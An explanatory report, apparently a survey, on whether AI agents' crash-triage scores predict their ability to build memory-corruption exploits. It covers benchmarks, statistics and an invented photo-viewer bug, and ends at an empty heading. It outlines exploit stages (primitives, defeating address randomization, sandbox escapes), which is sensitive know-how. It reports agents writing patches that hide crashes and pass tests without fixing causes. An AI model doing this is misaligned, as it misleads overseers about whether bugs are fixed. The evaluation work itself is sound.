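# Whether AI crash triage success predicts later exploit construction success

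## From a crash to a working exploit

Crash triage means finding out why a program crashed and judging whether an attacker could use the underlying fault. Exploit construction means turning that fault into control over the program. Security specialists have long done both by hand, and AI agents, which are language models that run tools and act over many steps, now do some of each. People who test these agents for dangerous abilities have a practical reason to ask whether success at triage predicts success at exploit construction on the same bug, across different models, and as models improve. The answer depends largely on how much the two tasks overlap, which is easiest to see by following a bug from crash to exploit.

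### Memory-safety bugs

Most of the relevant research concerns software written in C and C++, where programmers manage memory directly. A program requests a block of bytes, refers to it by its address, and frees it when it is no longer needed. The language does little to check that each use is valid. A memory-safety bug is a mistake that lets a program use memory it should not. In an out-of-bounds access, the program reads or writes outside a block. In a use-after-free, it keeps using a block after freeing it, when those bytes may already hold something else. In a type confusion, it treats one kind of data as another, such as a plain number as an address.

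In an older estimate, Google attributed about 70% of severe vulnerabilities in large C and C++ code bases to memory-safety bugs. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025), a ranking drawn from a catalogue of vulnerabilities with confirmed attacks, puts two types of these bugs, use-after-free and out-of-bounds writes, second and third. Command injection, which is not a memory bug, ranks first, so tests that start from a memory crash cover only part of what attackers do.

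Lantern, an invented photo viewer, plays slideshows from album files. For every picture, it keeps a record in memory and a count of how many parts of the program are using that record. When the count reaches zero, Lantern frees the record. The code that builds the slideshow stores each record's address but never raises the count. This causes no trouble with ordinary albums, but if an album lists the same picture twice, Lantern discards the duplicate, the count falls to zero, and Lantern frees the record while the slideshow still holds its address. Half a minute later, the slideshow reaches that picture, the drawing code reads the freed memory, and Lantern crashes.

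### Why the crash is often far from the fault

Lantern crashes while its drawing code is running, but the mistake is in the slideshow builder, which finished half a minute earlier. A developer investigating a crash usually starts with the stack trace, the chain of function calls in progress when the program crashed, and the slideshow builder isn't in it. *Static Exploration of Taint-Style Vulnerabilities Found by Fuzzing* (2017) makes the general point that a failure can appear long after the faulty instructions have left the active stack.

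A program often crashes in a different part of the code from the defect that caused the crash. *RootSink* (Sijwali, Lakshmanan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 1,954 crashes from open-source C and C++ projects and compared each with the developers' fix. In half of them, the fix did not touch the file where the program crashed. The researchers also applied the pieces of each fix one at a time to see whether any single piece would stop the crash. Of the 1,162 pieces that did and that they could place in a function, 413 lay outside every function on the stack trace. This count is rough, because a piece that stops the crash need not mark the actual defect. Two raters checked a sample of 53 pieces and judged that 68% and 92% of them did.

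Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KernelDiag*, found that in 115 of the 279 Linux kernel crashes they examined, the diagnostic material never mentioned the faulty function. A crash can also occur long after its cause. In one embedded-device software crash in *FirmRCA* (2024), the cause lay 42,177 instructions before the crash, more than half of the recorded run.

### What a sanitizer report shows

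An ordinary build of a program may not crash when it misuses memory, because a stray read can return a leftover value and the program continues. Developers therefore test with a sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler inserts to catch bad accesses as they happen. The example report in Clang's *AddressSanitizer* documentation gives the type of error, whether the access was a read or a write, its size in bytes, and where the address lies relative to the nearest block of memory. Because the example is a use-after-free, the report also includes stack traces for the bad access, the earlier free, and the original allocation. The Linux kernel has its own sanitizer, and the *Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN)* page of its documentation describes the bug type in a report's title as a best guess from limited information.

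For Lantern, the three traces would lead to the drawing code, the clean-up routine that freed the record, and the album loader that created it, all of which worked correctly. None of the traces includes the slideshow builder, where the count should have gone up. Here too, the invented case resembles the real ones. The raters for Sijwali and colleagues examined 51 locations that the dataset had taken from sanitizer reports as the origin of the bad memory, and judged only 8% and 14% of them to be the defect. Sanitizer reports are very good evidence of the final memory error but much weaker evidence of its cause.

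### One bug, stage by stage

A fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs, exposes Lantern's bug by producing an album with a duplicate picture. At this stage, it is only necessary to show that the album triggers this bug, which it does if it crashes the vulnerable version and runs cleanly on the fixed one. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses this comparison to grade triggering in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. An input that passes is a proof of concept (PoC), which triggers the bug without taking control of the program. Some serious bugs rarely produce an input that passes. Lee and Brumley point out that faults in V8's compiler seldom cause a crash, because their immediate effect is wrong machine code, which neither sanitizers nor crash comparisons detect.

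The next step is to find the root cause. A diagnosis has to identify the faulty code and explain how the mistake leads to the crash. In Lantern, the mistake is the missing count in the slideshow builder. A diagnosis is hard to prove because a patch can stop the crash without fixing the cause. For example, a programmer could add a check to the drawing code that skips suspicious records. The album would stop crashing Lantern, but the slideshow would still hold dead addresses that could cause another feature to fail.

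*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, where an AI agent's patch stopped a crash without fixing its cause. The sanitizer report pointed to the virtual machine, which runs compiled programs, but the bug was in the compiler, which passed on arguments in the wrong form. The agent added a guard to the virtual machine. This stopped the known crash, but a similar operation on arrays still read out of bounds, and programs that had never crashed could still silently compute with the wrong arguments. Stopping one crash is therefore weak evidence that an agent has diagnosed the bug. *PatchBench* also requires that a patch withstand other inputs that trigger the same bug, and that ordinary inputs behave as they do under a hand-checked repair.

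Someone then has to make the exploitability judgment, deciding whether an attacker could get more than a crash out of the bug, and how much more. In Lantern, an analyst would want to know whether the drawing code only reads from the dead address or also writes to it, and whether an album's contents can influence what the code finds there. A working exploit would prove a verdict of "probably exploitable" right, but nothing comparable can prove the opposite verdict, because a failed attempt may only mean that the person or agent making it was not good enough. The 898 test tasks in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) have this problem, since not all of them have a known exploit and some of the bugs may not be exploitable at all.

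So far, the attacker has only an accidental crash. Exploit construction begins with a primitive, a reliable, controlled effect such as reading or writing memory of the attacker's choice. In Lantern's case, that would be an album that makes the viewer read any address the attacker picks, every time, whereas the original album made it crash on one invalid address. To check a reading primitive, Lee and Brumley's grader places a fresh random number in memory, and the agent's code must return it. The grader repeats this over three rounds with new numbers, so the agent gets no credit for a value it happened to observe once.

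An attacker with a primitive still has to get past mitigations, which are built-in defences that make bugs harder to exploit without removing them, to achieve a full takeover. One common mitigation loads a program's code and data at random addresses each time it starts. On a normal computer, an attacker who can make Lantern read any address therefore still has to find out during the run what is stored where. Another mitigation places a secret value on the stack so that the program can detect an overwrite. A sandbox confines the damage to one part of the program or system. The test of an exploit is whether it succeeds with these defences on, in an ordinary configuration and across fresh starts.

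These two stages do not always happen in order, because a primitive that reveals an address may itself defeat address randomization. Sandboxes complicate the sequence further. Lee and Brumley grade primitives that work only inside V8's sandbox separately from those that reach the whole process, because the latter let an attacker do far more.

The final stage is code execution, where opening the album runs the attacker's instructions with all the access that Lantern has. Convincing proof is an act that only such code could perform. In ExploitGym, the agent must retrieve a newly generated secret that it lacks permission to read. Because an agent may get to the secret through a different, easier bug, Wang and colleagues also have a second AI agent read the record of the attempt and check that the exploit depends on the assigned bug. Without that check, nobody could match an agent's exploit to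 its diagnosis of the same bug.

### Looking backward and looking forward

Diagnosing a crash means reconstructing the one sequence of events that led to it, mostly from source code. KernelDiag's agents start from the crash report, the logs and the operations that triggered the crash, and reason back through the kernel's source to the earliest point where something went wrong. Source code is not always enough. In one case that the system got wrong, a faulty change to screen dimensions led to a crash in a different subsystem, and the available material lacked the steps in between. Wang and colleagues suggest that watching the kernel run, with breakpoints or extra logging, could supply those steps. The purpose would still be to observe what the program did.

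To construct an exploit, an attacker starts from the fault and works out what else the program could be made to do. Source code is less help here, because it does not determine how data will be arranged in memory during a particular run. The ExploitGym paper (Wang and colleagues) similarly contrasts earlier benchmarks, which mainly require reasoning about source code, with exploitation, which requires precise reasoning about memory layout and machine state at run time. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, had already written in 2015 that fully reliable exploits for memory corruption are unusual, because someone attacking a browser, a kernel or a remote service typically faces memory in an unknown state.

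Diagnosing a crash and building an exploit call for different builds of the same program. AddressSanitizer halts a program at the first bad access because, according to Clang, corrupted memory leaves the program in an inconsistent state and later reports could mislead. That is sensible for diagnosis, but exploit construction starts after the bad access, so ExploitGym had to rebuild its ordinary application targets without sanitizers before any exploit could succeed. An agent could find Lantern's missing count, explain it correctly and write the right repair without learning what Lantern does after its memory is corrupted.

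Judging exploitability is part of triage, because analysts do it before anyone builds an exploit, but it is a prediction about exploit construction. A model could therefore be good at the rest of triage and bad at judging exploitability, or the reverse.

### Why evaluators want a stand-in

Triage is faster and cheaper to test. The scorer that Sijwali and colleagues released applies a patch, rebuilds the program and replays the crash in a median of 88 seconds, and Shen and colleagues capped one patching test at $5 per task. In ExploitBench, a single attempt at a single bug cost an average of $203.93 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and $51.40 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Testing Mythos Preview once, with three attempts on each of 41 bugs, would therefore cost about $25,000. These figures compare different tasks, and a patch that only silences the crash can pass the 88-second check, so the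 gap would be smaller for a test of real diagnosis. Triage is also safer to test, because a successful run produces an explanation or a repair, while a successful exploit run produces a working attack on real software. Wang and colleagues needed special access to models with their usual safety filters off. The developers' fix also gives triage something close to an answer key, which exploit construction often lacks. Evaluators would therefore like to use a triage score in place of the harder test, mainly as an early warning that a model is nearing a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards.

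## What "predicts" can mean, and the argument that diagnosis comes first

The claim that triage success predicts exploit construction success could mean three things. The same-bug claim is that an agent is more likely to exploit a bug it has diagnosed. The across-model claim is that models that are better at triage are also better at building exploits. The over-time claim is that models become good at triage first and at exploit construction later, with enough time in between for someone to act on the warning. Early warning depends on the over-time claim. Evidence for the other two claims is easier to collect, but both could be true even if models gained the two abilities at the same time.

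### Measuring each claim

An evaluator can test the same-bug claim by recording which bugs in a set a single model diagnosed and which it exploited. The base rate is the share of all the bugs that the model exploited. The conversion rate, P(exploit | diagnosed), is the share of the diagnosed bugs that it exploited. The claim holds if the conversion rate is clearly higher than the base rate.

The comparison has to stay within one model. If an evaluator pools results from a strong model and a weak one, diagnosis will seem to help even if it doesn't, because the strong model will have done well at both tasks and the weak one badly at both. Easy bugs cause a similar problem, because a simple bug may be easy to diagnose and easy to exploit for unrelated reasons. A cleaner test would run one model on the same bug many times, then compare exploit success in the runs where it diagnosed the bug correctly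 and the runs where it didn't.

Testing the across-model claim requires a rank correlation. The evaluator ranks the models by triage score and again by exploit score, then takes the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. With *n* models and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). It is 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are largely unrelated.

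The measure for the over-time claim is lead time, the time between when a model first reaches a pass mark for triage and when a model first reaches one for exploit construction. The evaluator chooses both pass marks, and the result depends heavily on them.

Here are four invented models, each tested on the same 100 bugs:

| Model | Release | Bugs diagnosed | Exploited, among diagnosed | Exploited, among undiagnosed | Exploited in total |
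|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | January | 80 | 8 (10%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 8 |
| Birch | April | 60 | 12 (20%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 14 |
| Cedar | July | 70 | 21 (30%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 24 |
| Elm | October | 50 | 25 (50%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 30 |

The same-bug claim holds for every model. Elm exploited half of the bugs it had diagnosed, compared with 30% of all bugs, and even Ash did slightly better on bugs it had diagnosed. The across-model claim fails, with a rank correlation of −0.8 between diagnosis and exploitation. Ash diagnosed the most bugs and exploited the fewest, while Elm did the opposite. An evaluator who used triage scores to decide which model most needed safeguards would therefore have picked Ash, the model least able to build exploits.

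With pass marks of 70 diagnoses and 20 exploits, there is still a six-month lead time of sorts, because Ash passes the diagnosis mark in January and Cedar passes the exploit mark in July. Lowering the exploit mark to 10 shortens the lead to three months, and raising it to 30 lengthens it to nine. But triage scores mostly fell over the year, so nobody watching them would have predicted the exploits.

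Other results could also support one claim but not another. If each new model were better at both tasks than the last, the rank correlation would be 1, but the lead time could be zero. If the models improved at both tasks but each was no more likely to exploit bugs it had diagnosed than bugs it hadn't, the across-model claim would hold and the same-bug claim would fail.

When a test covers few models, one unusual model can determine whether the across-model claim appears to be true. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. It used 88 puzzles from security competitions, each with a hidden string to recover, and measured both the share of puzzles each model solved and the share of eight stages it completed, from inspecting the file to producing the answer. Codex, a coding model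 from OpenAI, had the highest stage score (0.621) but the lowest solve rate (0.447). Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate (0.624) but a below-average stage score. The rank correlation between the two scores works out at only about 0.1, even though producing the answer counts towards both. Without Codex, it would be about 0.6. Reverse engineering is only an analogy here, but tests of exploit construction also tend to cover few models.

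### Required and enough

Much of the appeal of all three claims comes from the idea that nobody can exploit a bug without understanding it. If that is true, diagnosis is necessary for an exploit, but an agent may still fail to exploit a bug it has diagnosed.

If diagnosis is necessary, a model can't exploit more bugs than it diagnoses, so a very low diagnosis score would be reassuring. A high score only removes that ceiling. Necessity also has an awkward consequence for the same-bug measure. If every exploited bug is also a diagnosed bug, the conversion rate equals the base rate divided by the share of bugs diagnosed:

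P(exploit | diagnosed) = P(exploit) / P(diagnosed)

As models get better at triage, a successful diagnosis becomes less informative about whether an exploit will follow. The conversion rate is four times the base rate for a model that diagnoses a quarter of the bugs, but almost the same as the base rate for a model that diagnoses nearly all of them.

On some competition problems, agents have already reached that point. *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster by Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, tested two agents on 28 exploitation challenges from competitions held after the models' training data ended. Each agent had up to three attempts of an hour at each challenge. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, identified the vulnerability in 27 challenges and solved 11. OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-5.3, identified it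 in 26 and solved 16. The Claude agent's base rate was therefore 39%, and its conversion rate from identification to exploit was 41%. The OpenAI agent's rates were 57% and 62%. Identifying the vulnerability is the test's nearest equivalent to diagnosing a crash, though finding a flaw in a small competition program isn't quite the same task.

The agents mostly got stuck later, when they had to learn memory addresses in the running program. Address randomization hides these addresses, and a correct account of the bug doesn't contain them. The Claude agent got through that stage in only four of the 17 challenges it failed, and the OpenAI agent in two of its 12.

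Agents also fail at execution. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes agents that identified the right line of attack but then issued malformed commands or misused their tools. Others completed the separate stages of an attack but couldn't combine them.

Good triage may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's exploit score in a test described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The test gives a model a collection of Firefox crashes, and the model decides which are worth pursuing and tries to build an exploit. Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, did better after the testers removed the two most exploitable bugs. From a few transcripts, Anthropic guesses that Sonnet recognized those two as the best candidates but couldn't build primitives from them, and explored the other bugs properly only after the two were removed.

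### The argument and its premises

The argument for the over-time claim is roughly that building an exploit requires knowing what the bug permits and repeatedly diagnosing one's own failed attempts, so it draws on the same reasoning about programs as crash triage. Triage is the simpler use of that reasoning, so models should get good at it first and at exploit construction later.

None of the premises is silly, but the evidence for them varies, and the conclusion needs something that the premises don't supply.

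### Does an exploit require knowing what the bug permits?

The most direct evidence comes from web applications. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents cooperate to attack known vulnerabilities. The agents received the type of weakness, its file and line numbers, the application's source code, and a running copy to attack. In up to five runs per vulnerability, they exploited 12 of 40 (30%). A version without the type, location and source code exploited 10%.

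That is close to the experiment an evaluator would want, because it changes what the agents know about the bug and keeps the model the same. But the agents without the location also lost the source code and the helper agent that read it, so some of the gain must have come from being able to read the program.

Sajadi and colleagues then examined why the better-informed version failed. They set aside three of the 28 unexploited vulnerabilities as poor fits for the system, and two of the researchers read the records of the remaining 25. In 15 cases, the agents misunderstood what the vulnerability allowed. Sometimes they made wrong assumptions about logins and permissions, or took the label for the weakness too literally. In three cases they imagined defences that didn't exist, and in two they declared the bug unexploitable too soon. A failure could have several causes. The agents also attacked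 the wrong part of the application in 11 cases, neglected some necessary preparation in 11, and built inputs badly in only six.

So misunderstanding was a more common problem than clumsy execution. But these agents already had the location of the faulty code, a large part of what a diagnosis provides. They misunderstood how an attacker could use it, which is closer to a failure of exploitability judgment. A triage test that only checked whether agents could find the faulty lines would have missed this problem. The count also covers only failed runs, so to show that understanding is necessary, someone would have to check whether the agents in successful runs had understood their bugs. Perhaps some hadn't.

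Web bugs are also limited evidence about memory bugs. Lee and Brumley argue that exploiting a web vulnerability is essentially a single step, with no sophisticated primitives to construct. Sajadi and colleagues also used GPT-4o, now an old model.

A study of the Linux kernel is closer to crash triage, although it tests only whether agents can trigger bugs, not exploit them. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the developers' patches for 100 exploitable kernel bugs and asked for an input that would trigger each one. The best configuration succeeded on 56. Without the written message that accompanies each patch, which often explains the bug, it succeeded on 39. Thirteen of the bugs that the agents never triggered in any configuration have technical write-ups, and for eight of these the agent's account of the root cause was wrong or incomplete. In one case, the agent concluded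 that the bug corrupted a particular kind of kernel object because the patch mentioned it, and worked only on that object, when the bug actually corrupted a related object that the patch never named.

Pu and colleagues conclude that success depends primarily on accurate root-cause analysis. That seems right for triggering the bug. It supports a link from diagnosis to a PoC, but leaves open whether there is a link from a PoC to an exploit.

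The main objection to the premise is that trial and error can work without a correct explanation. An agent can try many variations with little effort, and running an exploit shows whether it works. Willison (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a short commentary on an essay by the security specialist Thomas Ptacek, attributes agents' success in this field to built-in knowledge, pattern matching and brute force. In the web study, ready-made attack tools sometimes produced working inputs after the agents had repeatedly failed to write their own. An agent in that position needs to know which tool to run, which takes much less understanding than knowing why the attack works.

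Benkraouda and colleagues call successes of this kind "solved-without-understanding", meaning that the agent produced the answer without the analysis that should have led to it. They report the pattern on the easier of their two puzzle sets, but it is hard to know how much of it is real. Models could recite some of the answers in that set from the puzzle descriptions alone, so memory explains part of it. The AI grader was also strict. When a human expert rechecked 15 runs, the expert credited one successful agent with all four comprehension stages, while the grader had credited it with none. Exploits add a further complication because an agent may succeed through a different bug from the one supplied.

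Understanding a bug usually seems to help in exploiting it, but the stricter claim that no exploit is possible without a correct diagnosis seems unproven. If that claim is false, even a low triage score doesn't guarantee that a model will fail to build an exploit.

### Diagnosing one's own failures

Memory bugs provide better support for the premise about failed attempts. Fujiwara and colleagues describe a challenge in which the Claude agent correctly triggered a use-after-free, but doing so damaged the records that the program uses to track free memory, and every later step failed. The agent never worked out why and kept retrying the same approach. Seven challenges involved bugs of this general kind, in memory that a program requests and frees as it runs. Each agent identified the flaw in six of them, but the Claude agent solved none and the OpenAI agent solved two.

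For eight of the hardest challenges, the researchers gave each agent the logs of its own earlier failures. Success per attempt rose from 2% to 26%, which they attributed to the agents correcting their strategy. We would expect such a large increase if learning from failure were the hard part, but the logs also contain useful work that the agents didn't have to repeat, which may explain some of the improvement.

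Doubling the time limit to two hours also raised the Claude agent's total from 11 to 16 and the OpenAI agent's from 16 to 23. Some of the original failures were therefore due to lack of time, regardless of what the agents understood. Extra resources helped much less in reverse engineering, where Benkraouda and colleagues found that a larger budget, more rounds or a push to persist turned only 10% to 15% of failed runs into successes.

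Sajadi and colleagues saw the same kind of repetition. In one failed run, an agent sent malformed requests to a web application, took the lack of a response as a sign that a defence was working, and kept sending them.

Exploit construction probably involves a lot of diagnosis, but this diagnosis differs from crash triage. An agent debugging its own exploit is dealing with damage it caused itself rather than looking for a programmer's mistake, and the running program may give no sign of what went wrong.

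The two studies of memory bugs point to that difference. When Pu and colleagues took away their agents' debugger, which inspects a program while it runs, their best configuration triggered only one percentage point fewer bugs, so reading the code was mostly enough. Fujiwara and colleagues, who studied full exploits, suggest that agents need ways to inspect memory at every stage so that they can notice corruption before going on. A model could be excellent at explaining crashes from source code and still be poor at explaining why its exploit doesn't work. Triage scores would not reflect this unless the tests included some failed exploits.

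These studies are also becoming outdated quickly. In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes them as its strongest models yet at cyber tasks, with Mythos 5.1 well ahead of Claude Opus 5 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym. An agent built on one of them might notice corrupted memory that Opus 4.6 missed, but it would still need to diagnose failed attempts.

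### Shared reasoning without a lead

The last premise is that both tasks draw on the same reasoning. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software. They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model better at patching vulnerabilities. This is a developer's explanation rather than an experimental result, but the people who trained the model are in a good position to know.

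General ability could raise both triage and exploit scores without either skill contributing to the other, just as age gives children both bigger feet and better reading. That would explain the across-model claim but would not support the same-bug claim. To test whether diagnosis itself helps, an evaluator would have to give agents correct diagnoses of some bugs and withhold them for others, keep everything else the same, and compare how often the agents build working exploits.

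Models can also earn credit on triage without much of the reasoning it shares with exploit construction. *Beyond True or False* (2026), a study of vulnerability reports written by language models, found flawed reasoning in 2,846 of 4,560 instances. Even correct reasoning often relied on surface features of the code, and models failed more often after superficial changes to it. A model that recognizes a familiar bug by its appearance may name it correctly with little understanding of what the program would do next.

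Even if the premise is true and exploit construction simply needs more of the same ability, triage would still come first. As a toy example, suppose a diagnosis takes two correct steps in a row, an exploit takes 20, and a model has the same chance of getting each step right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Diagnosis (2 steps) | Exploit (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 1% |
| 90% | 81% | 12% |
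| 95% | 90% | 36% |
| 98% | 96% | 67% |

In this calculation, diagnosis is well advanced before exploits become common only because exploits are harder. A successful diagnosis does nothing to help with an exploit. The particular numbers don't mean much, because real steps aren't independent and agents can go back and try again.

The calculation shows two problems for early warning. First, between the second row and the last, the diagnosis score rises by 15 points and the exploit score by 55. Someone watching only the diagnosis score would see a good model get slightly better while exploits went from rare to routine. Second, the table has no dates. Models might take two years to move from the first row to the last, which would give a long warning, or a single new model might make the whole jump, which would give none. The premises can make it likely that triage comes first, but they can't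 establish how far ahead it will be, and the over-time claim needs both.

### Who says that one leads to the other

The published statements closest to the over-time claim are about finding bugs, not triaging crashes. In March 2026, after a project with Mozilla to find flaws in Firefox, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. It added that the gap was unlikely to last very long at the current rate of progress, but it did not argue that a bug-finding score could be used to predict when exploit construction would catch up.

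*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the expected order in ExploitBench results. All the models tested could reach or trigger the bugs, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress on primitives inside V8's sandbox. This fits the over-time claim if triggering can stand in for triage.

Lee and Brumley come closest to denying the claim. They call triggering a bug and exploiting it "fundamentally different tasks", and point out that a fuzzer can do the triggering. They also write that each tier of their grading scheme "strictly enables the next". These statements are consistent because a step can be necessary for the next one but still predict it poorly. Lee and Brumley therefore measure the chance that an attempt that reaches one tier also reaches the next.

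They do propose a leading indicator, but it doesn't involve triage. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, built far more complete exploits than any public model they tested, and they treat that gap as a sign of what public models will be able to do later. This forecasts exploit results from earlier exploit results, so it doesn't address whether triage is a good substitute. It also works only if someone has already run the expensive exploit test on the most advanced model.

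Ptacek's prediction is the most worrying for anyone hoping for a long lead between triage and exploit construction. In the essay that Willison quotes, he expects the improvement in frontier models to be "a step function" rather than gradual. If he is right, models could acquire triage before exploit construction, as expected, but still acquire both within a single release.

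## How well AI agents diagnose crashes, and what the tests measure

Researchers count at least four different achievements as triage success. In Lantern's case, an agent could point to the slideshow builder, explain the missing count, write a patch that stops the crash, or use a written description of the bug to produce an album that triggers it. Only the first two together make a diagnosis. Published scores on these tasks range from about 5% to almost 90%, largely because the tasks differ.

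### Locating the faulty code

KernelDiag's agents rank the files and functions that may have caused each Linux kernel crash. Wang and colleagues found that, across 279 crashes, they ranked the right file first in 66% of cases and the right function first in 33%. The right function was in the top ten in 70% of cases.

Localization scores depend heavily on whether the crash reports or logs contain the faulty function's name. When they did, KernelDiag ranked the function first in 53% of cases. When they didn't, it succeeded in six of 115 cases, or 5%, and the two rival tools succeeded in none. An evaluator could therefore substantially change a tool's score just by changing the mix of crashes.

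The researchers also tested KernelDiag on 50 crashes from after the model's training data ended. It did better on these, ranking the right file first in 70% and the right function first in 48%. That is good evidence against memorization, but the newer set was also easier, because the function's name was missing from only 24% of the crashes, compared with 41% in the main set.

Most of these results come from DeepSeek-V3, a model released in December 2024, so they are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. A second model, Qwen3-Max, ranked the right function first for 102 crashes, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 93, but both models did so for only 59 of the same crashes. One model's correct diagnoses therefore only weakly predict which bugs another model will diagnose.

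*From Trace to Line* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test on 50 crashes in open-source C and C++ projects, in which an agent had to name the exact lines that the developers' patch changed. The best configuration found 54.8% of those lines, while the best score for flagging the right chunk of code was 58.0%. In the basic setup, GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini both scored 44.3% on chunks, but GPT-5 found 41.7% of the lines and GPT-4o-mini found only 22.6%.

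The agent relied heavily on evidence from running the program, such as sanitizer reports and stack traces. When the researchers removed the component that gathers this evidence, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored zero on both measures.

Elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, time and attempts used to bring out what a model can do, also had a large effect. The share of faulty lines that Qwen3 Next 80B found rose from 5.9% to 54.8% when the agent followed several chains of reasoning in parallel and pooled its guesses. Some of that gain may not be real. The score doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so adding more can't lower it. In the paper's worked example, the agent also compares its guesses with the developers' patch between rounds. If those comparisons influenced later guesses, the scores are too high.

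### Explaining the cause

An agent can find the right function and still get the root cause wrong. *Holmes* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing mobile-app crashes and scores function and root cause separately on 73 crashes. Without runtime logs, the system named the right function in 61 cases but the right root cause in only 38. Without evidence from the program's other threads (tasks running in parallel), it named the right function less often (57 cases) but the right cause more often (46).

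Explanations are also hard to grade. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score KernelDiag's explanations from 1 to 5, with the official patch as a reference. The explanations averaged 3.65 for agreement with the real cause when KernelDiag had ranked the right function first, and 2.48 when it hadn't. The averages for clarity were 4.28 and 4.18, which is not a statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest that a model can write a coherent explanation about the wrong function. A reader who didn't already know the cause would have trouble telling whether a clear explanation was correct.

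Even graders who know the real cause of a crash disagree about how much credit an explanation deserves. On the crashes where KernelDiag ranked the right function first, human kernel testers gave its explanations 4.81 for agreement with the real cause, more than a point above the average score GPT-5.2 gave as a grader. Explanation scores from different studies are therefore hardly comparable.

Missing evidence explains only some wrong diagnoses. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes fuzzing tests for software libraries and decides whether the library or the test caused each crash. About a fifth of the crashes it attributed to the library were false alarms. The researchers caught 20 of these by reproducing the crashes themselves, and in eight of them the agent had the relevant evidence but still drew the wrong conclusion.

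*SoK* (2026), a September survey of how people find, understand and fix kernel bugs, concludes that root-cause analysis is the hardest problem in triage and still depends on experts. Judging exploitability is a separate difficulty. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) reports that models tend to struggle to decide whether a real crash is serious enough to report.

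### Stopping the crash

Agents do much better when they only have to stop a crash. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) introduces Live-kBench, a benchmark built from 534 Linux kernel bugs reported between April 2024 and December 2025. An agent edits the kernel's source code, and the grader then tries 25 times to reproduce the crash. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74% of the crashes with its first submitted patch, though it could test drafts before submitting. Only 20% of its patches both stopped the crash and matched the developers' fix.

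The share of valid repairs is probably between those two figures. An AI judge counted patches as matching only if they had the same structure and logic, so a sound repair written differently would not count. But the 74% includes patches that only hide the symptom.

The researchers also varied the help that Gemini 3 Pro received:

| Help available to the agent | Crashes stopped | Patches matching the developers' |
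|---|---|---|
| No test runs | 58.1% | 15.0% |
| Test runs | 75.0% | 15.3% |
| Test runs and the names of the files to edit | 69.4% | 17.2% |

Letting the agent test its patches raised the crash-stopping score by 17 points, but it hardly changed the match rate and did not improve the overlap between the agent's edits and the functions the developers had changed. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to patches that suppressed the crash. Some returned early to avoid the faulty code, and others replaced a bad value with a harmless one. In Lantern, the equivalent would be the drawing code that skips suspicious records.

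Naming the right files for the agent had the opposite effect. The agent stopped fewer crashes but matched the developers slightly more often. The differences are small, but they show that better information about a bug can lower one so-called triage score while raising another.

Agents look better when people judge their patches by hand than the 20% match rate suggests, at least for ordinary programs. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared their patching agent, Kumushi, with OpenAI's Codex on 178 C and C++ bugs, using GPT-5.2 for both. Automated checks replayed the crash, ran the project's own tests and spent 12 hours fuzzing for variants. Kumushi's patches passed these checks for 85.4% of the bugs and Codex's for 86.0%.

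Three security researchers then examined each passing patch without knowing which agent had written it. They judged that 84.9% of Kumushi's passing patches and 77.8% of Codex's fixed the root cause, or about 72% and 67% of all the bugs. The difference between the agents could be due to chance. But on the 144 bugs where both agents' patches had passed testing, including twelve hours of fuzzing, the researchers preferred Kumushi's patch 68 times and Codex's 39 times, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

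The raters used the developers' patch only as a reference, because developers themselves often fix symptoms. This is a problem for every test that treats the developers' patch as the answer key, including KernelDiag's and Live-kBench's.

An agent can also find the right line and still fail to fix the bug. Wang, Basque and colleagues studied 24 bugs that an older agent, PatchAgent, had failed to fix in ten tries each. In nine of them, it looked at the correct line and then edited somewhere else. In another six, it edited the correct line, but its patches didn't compile or didn't stop the crash.

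The newest scores combine finding and patching bugs. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a model called Wonder led in November with 80.4%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 78.0% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.9%. These figures suggest that current models are well ahead of those in the kernel studies, but they include no separate score for explaining a cause.

### Triggering the bug

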